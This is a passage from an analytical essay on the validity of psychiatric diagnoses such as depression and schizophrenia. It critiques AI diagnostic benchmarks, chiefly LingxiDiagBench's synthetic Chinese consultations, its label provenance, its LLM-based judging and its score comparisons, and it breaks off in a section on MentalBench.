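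A simple model shows how much misdiagnosis this would take. Suppose two disorders share no genetic risk and their genetic effects are equally strong. If a share *m* of the people in each sample really have the other disorder, the genetic correlation will be:

2*m*(1 − *m*) / (*m*² + (1 − *m*)²)

With 10% misdiagnosed, the correlation is 0.22. Reaching the 0.68 for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder would require 28% of each sample to be misdiagnosed cases of the other disorder, and reaching the 0.90 for depression and anxiety would require 39%. Errors probably explain some of the overlap, especially for depression and generalised anxiety, which had two of the lowest kappas in the DSM-5 trials. They are unlikely to explain most of it, because clinicians would have to confuse these particular pairs of disorders very often. People who have both disorders also raise the correlation, even when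 clinicians diagnose them correctly.

Some genetic evidence points the other way. After removing the genetic risk shared by all 11 disorders, Keser and colleagues found 118 independent variants still associated with schizophrenia, 22 with bipolar disorder and 14 with depression. This suggests that schizophrenia involves genetic risk beyond a general vulnerability to psychiatric disorders. The counts are only a rough guide, because a model with one factor shared by all the disorders did not fit the data very well and larger studies find more variants. No variants remained for OCD or Tourette syndrome, even though common variants account for more of the risk in those two disorders than in any of the others.

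### Course of illness

A diagnosis that identifies an illness should also help a doctor predict what will happen to the patient. *Diagnostic Validators and the Question of What Really Exists*, in Psychiatric Times, lists schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, OCD and borderline personality disorder among the few diagnoses with reasonably consistent findings on course, outcome and genetics. Some of that consistency for schizophrenia comes from the DSM's requirement that signs of the illness last at least six months, which excludes people who recover quickly.

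In the Swedish registers, the risk of depression in a depressed person's sibling rose by about 5% with each additional episode the person had, levelling off after 10 to 12 episodes. It also rose by about 7% for every five years earlier that the person's depression began. Someone with a single episode at 45 and someone who has been ill repeatedly since 18 receive the same diagnosis, even though their siblings' risks differ.

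Robins and Guze might have taken this as a reason to split the category, as they did with good-prognosis schizophrenia. Costas supports a split, noting that early-onset and late-onset depression have very different genetic bases. But repeated episodes raised the siblings' risk of the other disorders nearly as much as their risk of depression. People with many episodes may therefore have a greater general vulnerability rather than a purer form of depression.

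Veldmeijer, Batstra and Van Os (2026) conclude in *The DSM needs more than revision* that DSM labels offer "no reliable prediction of prognosis or treatment response". This is plausible for individual patients, since people with the same diagnosis can have very different lives. It is too strong if it means that the labels carry no information, because a label can be informative about a group even when it predicts poorly for one person. Children with one parent diagnosed with schizophrenia have several times the usual risk of developing the disorder, yet 93% of such children in the Danish cohort did not develop it.

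### Treatment and laboratory findings

Response to treatment is weak evidence for a diagnosis if the same drug helps people with many diagnoses. Doctors prescribe selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), a common class of antidepressant, for several disorders, so a patient who recovers on an SSRI may have had depression or an anxiety disorder. The treatments that Spitzer cited against Rosenhan, lithium for mania and tranquillisers for schizophrenia, were better evidence because the two diagnoses seemed to need different drugs.

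More recent findings suggest that the differences that matter for treatment may lie within a diagnosis or cut across several. The psychiatrist Awais Aftab summarises some of them in *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026):

- About 27% of people with depression have raised levels of C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, and they respond better to certain other antidepressants than to SSRIs.
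- About 25% of people with depression show reduced activity in brain regions involved in cognitive control. They do not respond well to standard SSRI treatment but benefit from cognitive behaviour therapy or magnetic stimulation of the brain.
- Researchers have sorted people with psychosis into three "biotypes" using brain recordings, scans, eye tracking and cognitive tests. The biotypes cut across schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. One finding, which still needs confirmation, is that patients with low levels of a certain kind of brain activity may respond better to the drug clozapine.

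If these results hold up, which is still uncertain, "major depression" will be too coarse a label for choosing a treatment. In September 2026, a task force on drug trials called for common standards for biomarkers. Kuntz (2026), in *ACNP Position Paper Lays Out Roadmap for Biomarker-Guided Psychiatric Drug Trials*, reports that the main obstacle is now the lack of shared definitions and independent confirmation, rather than finding promising signals.

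No laboratory test can yet confirm depression or schizophrenia. Aftab quotes American Psychiatric Association experts as finding that, with the recent exception of Alzheimer's disease, no biomarker is accurate enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis. People whose genetic risk scores for schizophrenia are in the top tenth have 2.3 times the odds of the diagnosis. If the ordinary risk is 1%, theirs is about 2.3%, so nearly 98 in 100 will never develop it. Brain scans are no more specific. *Shared genetic architecture of cortical morphology and psychiatric disorders* explains that large imaging studies have found related patterns of cortical abnormality in depression, bipolar disorder, schizophrenia and OCD.

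The DSM contains so few disorders with a known biological cause partly because such disorders may be removed from it. The manual used to list Rett syndrome, a developmental disorder, alongside autism, but its editors removed it once researchers had worked out its genetic basis. According to *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM* (2026), by Maria Oquendo and colleagues, the removal led some American insurers to stop paying for treatment of the syndrome's psychiatric symptoms. The absence of biomarkers therefore counts against the current categories, but it does not show that researchers can never find biomarkers for psychiatric diagnoses.

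### Overlap and the number of ways to be depressed

About half of psychiatric patients have more than one diagnosis. This does not necessarily mean the categories are bad, since a person can have both diabetes and asthma. But the DSM's rules also produce some of the overlap by counting the same symptoms twice. Poor sleep, tiredness and trouble concentrating count toward both major depression and generalised anxiety disorder. Generalised anxiety disorder requires only three symptoms besides persistent worry that is hard to control, so a depressed patient with those three symptoms who has also worried constantly for six months already meets most of the criteria for a second diagnosis.

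At the same time, the rules group together patients who have little in common. Major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. The number of combinations that qualify can be worked out in two steps:

1. There are 126 ways to have exactly five of the nine symptoms, 84 ways to have six, 36 to have seven, 9 to have eight and 1 to have all nine. That makes 256.
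2. Some of these include neither low mood nor loss of interest. They draw all their symptoms from the other seven, which gives 21 ways to have five, 7 to have six and 1 to have seven, or 29 in all.

Subtracting 29 from 256 leaves 227 combinations. But three of the nine symptoms can go in opposite directions. Patients may sleep too little or too much, lose or gain appetite or weight, and become agitated or slowed down. Counting these opposites separately gives 945 combinations.

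Two patients who each have five symptoms may share only one. If that symptom is disturbed sleep, and one patient has insomnia while the other sleeps twelve hours a day, they may have no experience in common. Many of the 945 combinations are probably rare, so the figure reflects what the rule allows rather than what doctors usually see.

A diagnosis can be valid even when symptoms vary widely between patients. Schizophrenia requires at least two of five symptoms, at least one of which must be delusions, hallucinations or disorganised speech. This allows 25 combinations, and two patients can have no symptoms in common, yet family evidence supports the diagnosis much more strongly than it supports depression. An infection can also cause very different symptoms in different people, but doctors accept that these patients have the same disease because they can find the infection. Nobody has found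 anything comparable that the 227 symptom combinations for depression share.

It is also unclear where the threshold for diagnosing depression should be. Aftab quotes Spitzer's explanation for requiring five symptoms: "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much." By contrast, doctors can set a threshold for high blood pressure by looking at which patients later develop heart disease.

### Useful categories and real ones

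Kendell and Jablensky argued in 2003 that psychiatrists should distinguish the validity of a diagnosis from its usefulness. On their account, a diagnosis based on symptoms is valid only if researchers have shown that it has a natural boundary, with few patients falling between it and neighbouring diagnoses, or have found the biological cause that defines it. A diagnosis is useful if clinicians can learn something worth knowing from it about likely outcome, treatment or causes. They thought that most psychiatric diagnoses had not been shown to be valid, but that many were highly useful.

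A schizophrenia diagnosis, for example, is informative about a patient's family, even though the disorder's genetic risk overlaps heavily with that of bipolar disorder and many patients have features of both. Kendell and Jablensky's standard is demanding, and a psychiatrist who treats validity as a matter of degree, as Cronbach and Meehl's account allows, could reasonably call schizophrenia fairly valid and depression less so. The philosopher Jerome Wakefield is stricter, arguing in a passage quoted in *Psychiatry's New Validity Crisis* that most DSM categories lack construct validity because each covers conditions with many different causes.

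In 2010, Steven Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, warned about reification, which means treating a category that a committee invented as if it were a thing in nature. *Beyond DSM Categories* describes how reification affects research. Once scientists select patients by checklist, they start to treat its boundaries as natural and look for the biology of "major depression" as though there must be one. If the boundaries are wrong, the search will fail or produce vague results, and the researchers may blame their instruments rather than the category.

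A diagnostic benchmark can have the same effect. If developers train and rank models on how well they reproduce DSM labels, a model that grouped patients in a better way would lose points.

### Rival systems

The NIMH responded with the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), a framework for research rather than a diagnostic manual. A researcher using RDoC might study how strongly people with different diagnoses, or none, respond to rewards, and look for related differences in genes, brain circuits and behaviour, instead of comparing people with and without depression. Explaining why the institute was turning away from DSM-based research, Thomas Insel, then its director, wrote of the DSM, "The weakness is its lack of validity," in a statement quoted in *Is justice served by reliance on ICD and DSM classifications*.

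The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) stays closer to symptoms. Its developers look at which symptoms and traits tend to occur together, and arrange them on scales from narrow to broad. Depression and generalised anxiety fall near each other on a distress scale. That scale and a fear scale are both part of a broad "internalising" spectrum. Patients receive a score on each scale rather than a yes-or-no diagnosis. This approach fits the genetic evidence well, and Aftab reports that HiTOP's broad spectra are more stable than DSM categories and have stronger links to validators. But a statistical pattern among symptoms also needs outside evidence to show that it reflects more than how people answer questions.

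Neither RDoC nor HiTOP has replaced the DSM in the clinic. Doctors have to decide whether to prescribe a drug or admit a patient to hospital, and insurers have to decide whether to pay, so any scale needs a cutoff. RDoC gives no instructions for diagnosing a patient, and the cutoffs for HiTOP's scores could be as arbitrary as the DSM's requirement of five symptoms for depression.

This is a large part of the case for keeping the current categories. Another part is that critics often attack a claim that few defenders make. *Our Closing Argument in Defense of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, published in Psychiatric Times, readily admits that many DSM diagnoses, including major depression, have low or marginal agreement, and that the vast majority lack specific biological validators. It compares a diagnosis to a map, which can be useful if its structure resembles that of the territory. The comparison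 is fair, but it leaves open how well a particular diagnosis does this. There is considerable evidence that schizophrenia corresponds to something real, and much less evidence that the line between depression and anxiety does.

### When validators disagree

More evidence will not always settle how to draw a category, because different validators can support different answers. Rodríguez Puente discusses Kendler's example of two ways to divide schizophrenia into subtypes. Tsuang and Winokur's version was more reliable and did better in follow-up assessments. The version in the ICD's ninth revision produced diagnoses that were more stable over the long term and ran more strongly in families. Further facts about the patients can't show which version is right, because the choice depends on whether one cares more about outcome or about finding genes.

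Miriam Solomon and Kendler argued in 2021 that this problem should be expected because the DSM's method combines eleven very different kinds of evidence. They saw a related problem in deciding how much evidence is enough. The DSM's list of high-priority validators solves neither problem, because someone had to choose the priorities. Rodríguez Puente concludes that value judgements are a necessary part of validation, not a contamination of it. That seems right, but it does not make every choice equally good. The evidence shows that schizophrenia runs in families and that no blood test detects it, whatever a committee's values are.

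Paul Meehl, Cronbach's co-author, hoped to reduce the role of judgement and developed statistical procedures to test whether a set of signs marks a real category or only the high end of a continuum. The DSM committees made little use of these procedures, partly because a real category may still not be useful to a clinician, and the procedures do not identify its cause.

### The 2026 roadmap

On 28 January 2026, the association published five papers on the future of the manual, summarised in *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026). The papers propose recording four kinds of information about each patient: life circumstances, biological findings, diagnoses, and symptoms that occur in many disorders, such as anxiety. The name would change from Diagnostic and Statistical Manual to Diagnostic and Scientific Manual.

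In the overview paper, Oquendo and colleagues address the complaint that the DSM has put reliability before validity. They call it a "valid concern" and report that several experts they interviewed do not think DSM disorders are natural kinds. They reply that nobody yet knows where the natural boundaries are, that clinicians and researchers need something to work with in the meantime, and that the field "has not yet identified any solutions ready for adoption". They also worry about reification, and hope that recording symptoms that cross diagnostic boundaries will reduce it.

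The DSM-III task force also left validation for later, but the argument for waiting was stronger then because nobody had tried it. After 46 years, the committee needs to explain why the next round of research should succeed where earlier rounds did not. Its best answer is probably the biological part of the proposal, since routine records of biomarkers could eventually help researchers redraw the categories. But a scan showing an overactive amygdala would not by itself show that the patient's recorded diagnosis was correct.

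The proposal would also let clinicians record a broad category, such as psychosis, when they do not know enough to be more specific. This would probably raise agreement, because two clinicians who disagree about whether a patient has schizophrenia or bipolar disorder may still agree on psychosis. It might not reduce validity, since the genetic evidence also supports broad groups better than narrow ones. However, clinicians would have less specific information for choosing a treatment.

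Nassir Ghaemi and Mark Ruffalo responded in Psychiatric Times in May 2026 with *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes*. They complain that the committee has again avoided the question of whether the diagnoses are real. By their count, psychiatrists had 14 valid diagnoses in the 1970s, which the DSM-III expanded to 292, so 278 of them (95.2%) were invalid. This overstates the case, because a diagnosis that nobody has tested may still be valid, and the evidence for the original 14 was itself incomplete.

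Ghaemi and Ruffalo offer three alternatives. The DSM could rank its diagnoses by the strength of their evidence, new research criteria based on four validators could replace it, or psychiatrists could use textbooks and ICD codes instead. Switching to textbooks and ICD codes would change little, because the ICD-11's symptom lists closely resemble those of the DSM-5. Whenever the validators conflicted, criteria based on them would run into the problem Solomon and Kendler described. A ranking is more practical, because it wouldn't require agreement on where the true boundaries lie.

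Veldmeijer and colleagues would keep broad labels such as depression and psychosis for administrative purposes, drop many of the finer distinctions, and have clinicians work out with each patient what the problem means and what would help. They would keep the broad labels partly because relying on dialogue alone would make care and research hard to standardise.

Aftab also wants the manual to show how good the evidence is for each diagnosis, including how well clinicians agree on it, how stable it is and what it predicts. The manual currently presents schizophrenia and disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a childhood diagnosis with far less support, in the same format and with the same apparent authority. A benchmark that awards one point for each correct label also gives them equal weight.

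## LingxiDiagBench: 16,000 synthetic consultations with diagnoses drawn from clinic records

LingxiDiagBench tests whether models can distinguish schizophrenia, depression and ten other categories by reading or conducting a psychiatric consultation in Chinese. Xu and colleagues, who work mainly at the company EverMind AI and the Shanghai Mental Health Center, used the records of real outpatients to create the main dataset of 16,000 synthetic dialogues with fictional patients. Each dialogue has a diagnosis attached, and 1,000 of them serve as the test set.

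### The history of one label

The diagnoses in LingxiDiagBench are ICD-10 codes, such as F32 for a depressive episode, recorded by the psychiatrists who saw the patients at a Shanghai hospital. Xu and colleagues collected recordings and reports from about 4,500 outpatients seen in 2023 and 2024. They transcribed the recordings with speech-recognition software, checked the transcripts by hand, and kept 1,709 cases with well-annotated medical records, leaving out nearly two-thirds of the patients. Selecting for good records may have favoured patients whose doctors had a clear idea of the diagnosis, but no one has published a comparison of the kept and excluded cases.

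If the woman's case was among the 1,709, the researchers entered her age, complaints and diagnosis into a knowledge graph, a network that links features found in the records. They used the graph to generate new records in which each feature appears about as often as it did among the real patients. Her F32 diagnosis would have affected the new records only by contributing to these frequencies.

A program might sample from the graph a 29-year-old man with poor sleep, trouble at work and the code F32. The program sampled the code along with his other features, so no doctor has diagnosed him.

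Two LLM agents then act out his consultation. The doctor agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and works through five phases: screening, assessment, a closer look at particular symptoms, suicide risk and a final check. The patient agent's instructions begin with its age, sex and diagnosis. The dialogue is edited to remove inconsistencies, and a model taking the test then has to read it and answer F32.

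Telling the patient agent its diagnosis could make the test easier. The agent is supposed to admit uncertainty when the record doesn't answer a question, but it may also elaborate briefly "based on diagnostic background". If the doctor agent asks about mornings and the record doesn't mention them, a model playing a depressed man may reply that mornings are the worst, because textbooks describe depression that way. The dialogue would then fit the label better than the sampled record did.

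Some of the twelve labels do not name a specific disorder. One is for counselling, one is for "others", and one, F39, is for an unspecified mood disorder. Doctors use F39 when a patient seems to have a mood disorder but there is too little information to say which, so the code partly reflects what the doctor knew that day. About 320 of the synthetic records have this label, and in each one the patient agent has to play someone with an unspecified mood disorder. An answer of "bipolar disorder" counts as wrong for these records, although a later visit might have shown that a real patient had it.

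### What the clinicians checked

Xu and colleagues present LingxiDiagBench as meeting the need for clinician-verified labels, and they credit it with a "golden standard" in a table comparing benchmarks. Elsewhere they refer to "clinically used diagnostic labels", which is more accurate because psychiatrists used these codes for real patients.

The only clinician review of the synthetic set that Xu and colleagues describe was a privacy check. Two licensed psychiatrists read random samples and confirmed that the dialogues contained no protected health information or anything else that could compromise a patient's privacy. A reviewer can do that without judging whether the patient has depression. Xu and colleagues do not say how many dialogues the psychiatrists read or whether they considered the diagnoses.

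For the real cases, the paper describes checks on the transcripts but not on the diagnoses. The developers call the 1,709 cases "verified" on the leaderboard site's *About the benchmark* page, but don't explain who verified them or what was checked. A summary that Xu and colleagues posted in June 2026, after the data-mining conference KDD had accepted the paper, adds new results but no diagnostic review. None of these sources reports kappa or any other measure of agreement between clinicians. The hospital may have its own checks, such as a senior doctor who reviews difficult cases, but on the published evidence, each real label comes from one routine diagnosis.

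Routine diagnoses often involve less checking than researchers would like. For example, doctors at the outpatient clinic studied in *BRS‐Assessed Resilience, Symptom Burden, and Functional Burden in Adolescents* did not use structured interviews. Two trained investigators therefore compared each recorded diagnosis with the patient's complaint, history and treatment plan, and a senior psychiatrist decided the unclear cases. The investigators could see the recorded diagnosis, so they were not labelling blind, but this check could catch a wrong code. Researchers could check the 1,709 Shanghai records in the same way.

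### No patient behind the label

There are good reasons for using synthetic data. Recordings of psychiatric consultations are extremely private, and the developers never release the real ones, but anyone can download the synthetic dialogues. The larger synthetic set also has more examples of uncommon diagnoses. It includes more than 200 cases of childhood-onset disorders, compared with some 26 among the real patients, or about 1.5%. And while a transcript contains only the answers to what the original doctor asked, a simulated patient can answer new questions, so researchers can test how well a model conducts an interview.

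Benchmark developers can sometimes protect privacy without using synthetic patients. *MentalSeek-Dx* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 712 real psychiatric records, and its developers processed the data entirely inside the hospital's own computer systems. But they excluded patients with more than one disorder and records with ambiguous conclusions, so the benchmark probably omits many cases on which clinicians would disagree.

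The main drawback of a synthetic case is that nobody can check whether its label is right about the patient. If someone doubted the real woman's diagnosis, a second psychiatrist could interview her, and the hospital could look up whether her diagnosis had changed since 2023. A doctor could have re-examined even Rosenhan's pseudopatients. The synthetic 29-year-old man has no later visits to look up.

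Suppose two psychiatrists read the man's dialogue, and one diagnoses depression while the other diagnoses a reaction to stress at work. The record behind the dialogue would not settle the disagreement, because its F32 only shows which code the program sampled. They could also check whether the text meets the ICD-10 criteria for a depressive episode. That would be a sensible test on the criteria reading, under which a label is right if the text fits the rules. It would not show which condition the man has, because he is synthetic and has no condition to diagnose.

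LingxiDiagBench's labels are true by construction only in the sense that its program assigned them to the simulated patients. Scientists often test a method on simulated data because they know the right answer. An astronomer who simulates a planet's orbit, for example, can check whether a program recovers the planet's mass, but that simulation rests on a well-tested theory of how mass affects an orbit. Nobody has a comparable theory of how depression produces what a patient says in a consultation. LingxiDiagBench relies instead on patterns in one hospital's records and on a language model's imitation of how a depressed person talks.

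Researchers can compare the synthetic patients as a group with real patients, though they cannot test each synthetic label. Xu and colleagues report that 35.2% of the real patients and 34.8% of the synthetic ones have a depressive episode, and the other diagnoses match about as closely. Ages match less well, with under-18s making up 0.8% of the real patients and 7.7% of the synthetic ones. The researchers also compared personal histories across age groups and, for three diagnoses, the length of the written complaints and illness histories.

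These comparisons cannot show whether symptoms are paired with the right diagnoses. For example, among 50 real patients with depression and 50 with anxiety, 40 of the depressed patients might wake too early but only 10 of the anxious ones. A synthetic set could have the same totals, with 50 patients per diagnosis and 50 early wakers, but have 25 early wakers in each group. Early waking would then no longer help distinguish the two diagnoses. The knowledge graph was presumably meant to preserve such links, but the published figures do not show how well it did.

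### The scores

In the benchmark's static test, models read a finished transcript. In the dynamic test, they interviewed a patient agent before giving a diagnosis. Xu and colleagues also ran both tests on the real cases, with the agent playing patients from the real records in the dynamic test. The table gives the highest score any method achieved on each task.

| Task | Static, synthetic | Static, real | Dynamic, synthetic | Dynamic, real |
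|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression or anxiety | 85.4% | 88.7% | 92.3% | 91.2% |
| Depression, anxiety, mixed or other | 47.9% | 52.4% | 43.0% | 44.0% |
| Twelve categories | 40.9% | 32.0% | 28.5% | 47.0% |
| Twelve categories, first diagnosis only | 49.6% | 52.2% | 37.5% | 47.0% |

The abstract's figures of 92.3% and 28.5% both come from dynamic tests on synthetic patients. Xu and colleagues blame poor questioning for the drop from static to dynamic tests on the harder tasks. All the models date from early 2026 or earlier, and several are small, so today's best models would probably do better.

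The 92.3% accuracy in telling depression from anxiety is less impressive than it looks. The published accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms) are consistent with a test of only 52 patients, 40 labelled with depression and 12 with anxiety. On that test, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, would have matched the label for 48 patients, while a program that always answered "depression" would have matched 40, or 76.9%. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 97%. The 92.3% was also the highest score among thirteen models, each tested with four interview styles.

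Kappa between DeepSeek's answers and the labels is about 0.80. In the DSM-5 field trials, kappa between pairs of clinicians diagnosing major depression in adults was only 0.28. The model's task was much easier, because it excluded people with both disorders and offered only two answers. Even so, the result depends heavily on the method and the cases. *Identifying Psychiatric Manifestations in Outpatients with Depression and Anxiety*, an earlier study that Xu and colleagues cite in describing their recordings, used 1,160 real interviews and separated the two diagnoses with 75.5% accuracy.

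The instructions for the four-way task define "mixed" to include both patients who meet the requirements for depression and anxiety and patients who reach the threshold for neither. The first group is more seriously ill, yet the same answer is correct for both. Clinicians in the DSM-5 field trials agreed no better than chance on mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, so some of the models' errors here may reflect a confusing category.

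On the twelve-way task, a patient can have two diagnoses, and the main accuracy figure seems to count an answer only if it contains exactly the right codes. Qwen3-8B scored 1.2% on the synthetic transcripts by this measure, probably because it listed too many codes, although its first diagnosis was right 45.9% of the time. In the dynamic tests with real records, exact-match and first-diagnosis accuracy are identical for every model, so the scoring appears to have been different there. The fair comparison for dynamic tests is therefore first-diagnosis accuracy, which was 37.5% on synthetic patients and 47.0% on real ones, rather than exact-match accuracy, which was 28.5% and 47.0%.

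Xu and colleagues give no result for psychiatrists, so it is hard to say whether 47% or 52% is a poor score. The doctors in Boberg's study chose the same diagnosis for a written case about 55% of the time, though they chose from a longer list and several cases were deliberately difficult. The best models would be close to human level if a second Shanghai psychiatrist read the real transcripts and matched the hospital's diagnoses 55% of the time, but far behind if the psychiatrist matched 85%.

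### Synthetic patients that scored higher than real ones

Xu and colleagues also tested whether their patient agents behaved like real patients. Three language models rated the answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, honesty, brevity, not volunteering information, emotional restraint and unpolished language. The best patient agent averaged 4.67, while real patients averaged 4.30 and scored lower on all six qualities.

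The ratings must partly measure something other than realism, because real patients cannot be less realistic than simulated ones. The judges' instructions described human answers as short, restrained and rough, with "annoyed", "tired" and "don't want to talk" as examples. The patient agent, unlike the real patients, was given some of the same guidance. Its instructions recommend the same three expressions, and both sets of instructions give "heart feels pressed down" as an example of what a real patient would not say.

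The honesty score was unfair to real patients in another way. Judges had to mark an answer down if it gave details that were not in the medical record or the earlier conversation. Such details are inventions when they come from a simulated patient, but a real patient could lose marks for mentioning true things that her doctor never wrote down. The real patients averaged 3.93 for honesty, compared with 4.51 for the best agent. Xu and colleagues suggest that mismatches between real conversations and records may have lowered the real patients' scores.

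The same instructions did make the agents much less wordy. When Qwen3-32B played patients using an older set of instructions from another project, it averaged only 3.05. The change is an improvement if patients in Shanghai usually give short, plain answers, as the researchers observed. But a patient agent can sound natural and still have a combination of symptoms that no psychiatrist would call depression.

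Another language model, GPT-4o, rated the doctor agents' interviews, and these ratings correlated only moderately with diagnostic performance (r = 0.43). With one style of interview, Kimi-K2-Thinking had the second-best ratings of thirteen models and the worst diagnostic score. Xu and colleagues conclude that interviewing well and diagnosing well are separate skills. A simpler explanation may be that they instructed GPT-4o to judge "an AI therapist's conversation" on matters such as professional boundaries and the therapeutic relationship, and a doctor agent can do very well on those without asking about mania.

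### The word-frequency classifier

The best overall score on the synthetic transcripts was 0.533, from a classifier that combines TF-IDF with logistic regression. Grok-4.1-Fast, the best LLM, scored 0.521. TF-IDF counts the words in a dialogue and gives more weight to those that are rare in other dialogues. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then learns from labelled examples which words go with which diagnosis. The classifier ignores word order, so it treats "I hear voices, not music" and "I hear music, not voices" as the same.

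The overall score is the unweighted average of eleven figures: three from the two-way task, three from the four-way task and five from the twelve-way task. Some of these figures show where the classifier gained its lead.

| Measure on synthetic transcripts | Word-frequency classifier | Grok-4.1-Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way accuracy | 0.753 | 0.841 |
| Four-way accuracy | 0.476 | 0.470 |
| Twelve-way accuracy | 0.268 | 0.351 |
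| Twelve-way, first diagnosis right | 0.496 | 0.465 |
| Twelve-way, right diagnosis among first three | 0.645 | 0.495 |
| Twelve-way macro F1 (all categories count equally) | 0.295 | 0.195 |
| Overall, average of all eleven figures | 0.533 | 0.521 |

Grok was clearly better than the classifier at telling depression from anxiety. The classifier's largest advantage was in having the right diagnosis among its first three. That measure favoured the classifier because it can rank all twelve diagnoses, while the LLMs were told to give no more than two. Averaged over the other ten measures, Grok leads by 0.523 to 0.522.

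The classifier had also trained for the task, with 14,000 of the 16,000 synthetic cases available after the researchers set aside 2,000 for validation and testing. From these it could learn how common each diagnosis was and which words accompanied it. The LLMs were given no labelled examples. This difference could easily explain why the classifier did better on the rarer categories, even if the synthetic dialogues were perfectly realistic.

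A more worrying explanation is that the wording of the synthetic dialogues reveals the label. One model generated all the dialogues, and the patient agent was given its diagnosis, so patients with the same diagnosis may use the same stock phrases. A classifier based on word counts would easily pick these up.

Some evidence on this comes from the real transcripts, where the classifier scored 0.491, below five of the six LLMs tested. The ranking changed mainly because five LLMs scored between 0.042 and 0.084 higher on real transcripts than on synthetic ones. The classifier's score fell by only 0.042, and the score of a similar word-frequency method, which uses a support vector machine instead of logistic regression, fell by 0.013. Both methods probably had far fewer real cases to learn from, which could explain drops of that size even if the classifier hadn't lost any giveaway phrases.

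Xu and colleagues saw better results on real patients in the dynamic tests too, and suggest that the real cases had more typical symptoms. This could be true if sampling from the graph sometimes combined features that rarely occur in one person. In the static tests, the doctor's questions may also explain the difference. A psychiatrist who suspects obsessive-compulsive disorder will ask about rituals and checking, so the questions in a real transcript contain clues about the eventual diagnosis. The observers in the DSM-III joint interviews could have picked up similar clues. A doctor agent that goes through the same five phases with everyone may give fewer of them. Researchers could test this by deleting the doctor's questions from both sets of transcripts and seeing how far the scores fall.

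### Do the same methods do well on real cases?

Someone choosing a model needs to know whether the methods that do best on the synthetic set also do best on real cases. Nine methods, six of them LLMs, have overall static scores on both.

| Method | Synthetic score (rank) | Real score (rank) | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, logistic regression | 0.533 (1) | 0.491 (7) | 36 |
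| Word frequency, support vector machine | 0.507 (2) | 0.494 (6) | 16 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.506 (3) | 0.548 (1) | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.479 (4) | 0.279 (9) | 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.474 (5) | 0.544 (2) | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.473 (6) | 0.529 (4) | 4 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 0.461 (7) | 0.524 (5) | 4 |
| Word frequency, random forest | 0.458 (8) | 0.403 (8) | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.448 (9) | 0.532 (3) | 36 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how similar the two orders are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated:

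rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is 9 and the squared differences add up to 134, so the correlation is 1 − 804/720, or about −0.12. Taken at face value, this correlation means that a method's rank on the synthetic set does not help predict its rank on the real one.

But the three word-frequency methods had training and the LLMs did not, so it makes sense to rank the six LLMs separately. The squared rank differences then add up to 26, and the correlation is 0.26.

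GPT-OSS-20B has a large effect on that figure. Without it, the squared differences add up to 6 and the correlation rises to 0.70. In the static twelve-way task, its first diagnosis was correct for only 5% of real transcripts, compared with 46.3% of synthetic ones. Yet it had the best overall score of any model in dynamic tests with real records. Its low static score seems more likely to reflect a problem with the format of its answers than an inability to diagnose real patients.

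The correlation is negligible (−0.12) across all nine methods but fairly strong (0.70) across five models, and there are too few methods to settle whether a relationship exists. A rough 95% confidence interval for the −0.12 runs from about −0.7 to 0.6. With five models, chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.70 or more about 12% of the time (14 of 120 possible orderings). Dropping a model after seeing its score weakens that evidence further, even with a good reason for dropping it. The four Qwen3 models are also closely related, so they are not really independent tests.

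Scores for more models would help, and the benchmark's developers could provide them. Seven more LLMs, including the two strongest, Grok-4.1-Fast and Claude-Haiku-4.5, have static scores on the synthetic transcripts but not on the real ones. Those two were probably not tested on the real transcripts because they run on their owners' servers, and the real data have to stay on the benchmark developers' servers.

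### Training on synthetic patients

In the June 2026 summary, Xu and colleagues report training two models on synthetic cases and testing them on real ones. On the twelve-way task, Qwen3-8B improved from 4.1% to 41.4% and Qwen3-32B from 20.4% to 39.7%. They regard these gains as evidence that the synthetic dialogues contain clinically meaningful knowledge.

This is the right kind of test because it uses real patients to check what a model learned from synthetic ones. If the synthetic labels had no connection with the symptoms, training on them should not help a model recognise real diagnoses. But much of the gain may have come from learning how to answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B's first diagnosis for a real patient was right 51.2% of the time. It seems to have scored only 4.1% because it listed extra codes, and a few thousand examples with one or two codes each would teach it to stop listing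 them. A program that gave every real patient the single code F32 would score up to about 35%, not far below the 41.4% reached after training.

Xu and colleagues could separate the two effects by reporting how often the model's first diagnosis matched the hospital's before and after training. If that figure also rose, for example from 51.2% to 60%, the model would have learned something from the synthetic cases about which symptoms go with which of the hospital's diagnoses. Checking whether those diagnoses were correct would require evidence about the 1,709 real patients, some of whom have probably returned to the hospital since.

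## MentalBench and PsyCoTalk: cases written to fit a diagnosis

The labels in LingxiDiagBench come, through several steps, from diagnoses that psychiatrists gave to real patients. MentalBench instead starts with a DSM-5 diagnosis, chooses symptoms to go with it, and has a language model write a patient who has those symptoms. A label made this way is valid only if the chosen symptoms meet the DSM-5 criteria and the written case includes them. Some of the published examples fail to meet one of these conditions.

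### From the manual to a patient

A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist helped the developers turn the DSM-5 rules for 23 disorders into a knowledge graph. Its entry for a depressive episode, for example, includes the DSM-5's minimum of five symptoms. The graph also lists forms that each symptom can take. Loss of interest, for instance, can appear as social withdrawal or indifference to success. Another 87 entries cover pairs of disorders that are easy to confuse. The choice between major depression and bipolar I disorder depends on whether the patient has ever had a full manic episode.

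A program uses the graph to create a "seed", a short list of symptoms with their duration. The benchmark has four kinds of case, and the published seeds for depression show how the four kinds differ.

| Kind of case | Symptoms in the seed | Added information | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | Eight, for 14 months | None | Major depression |
| Self-report | Four, for five months | None | Major depression |
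| Two-answer | The same four | Some manic symptoms | Major depression and bipolar I disorder |
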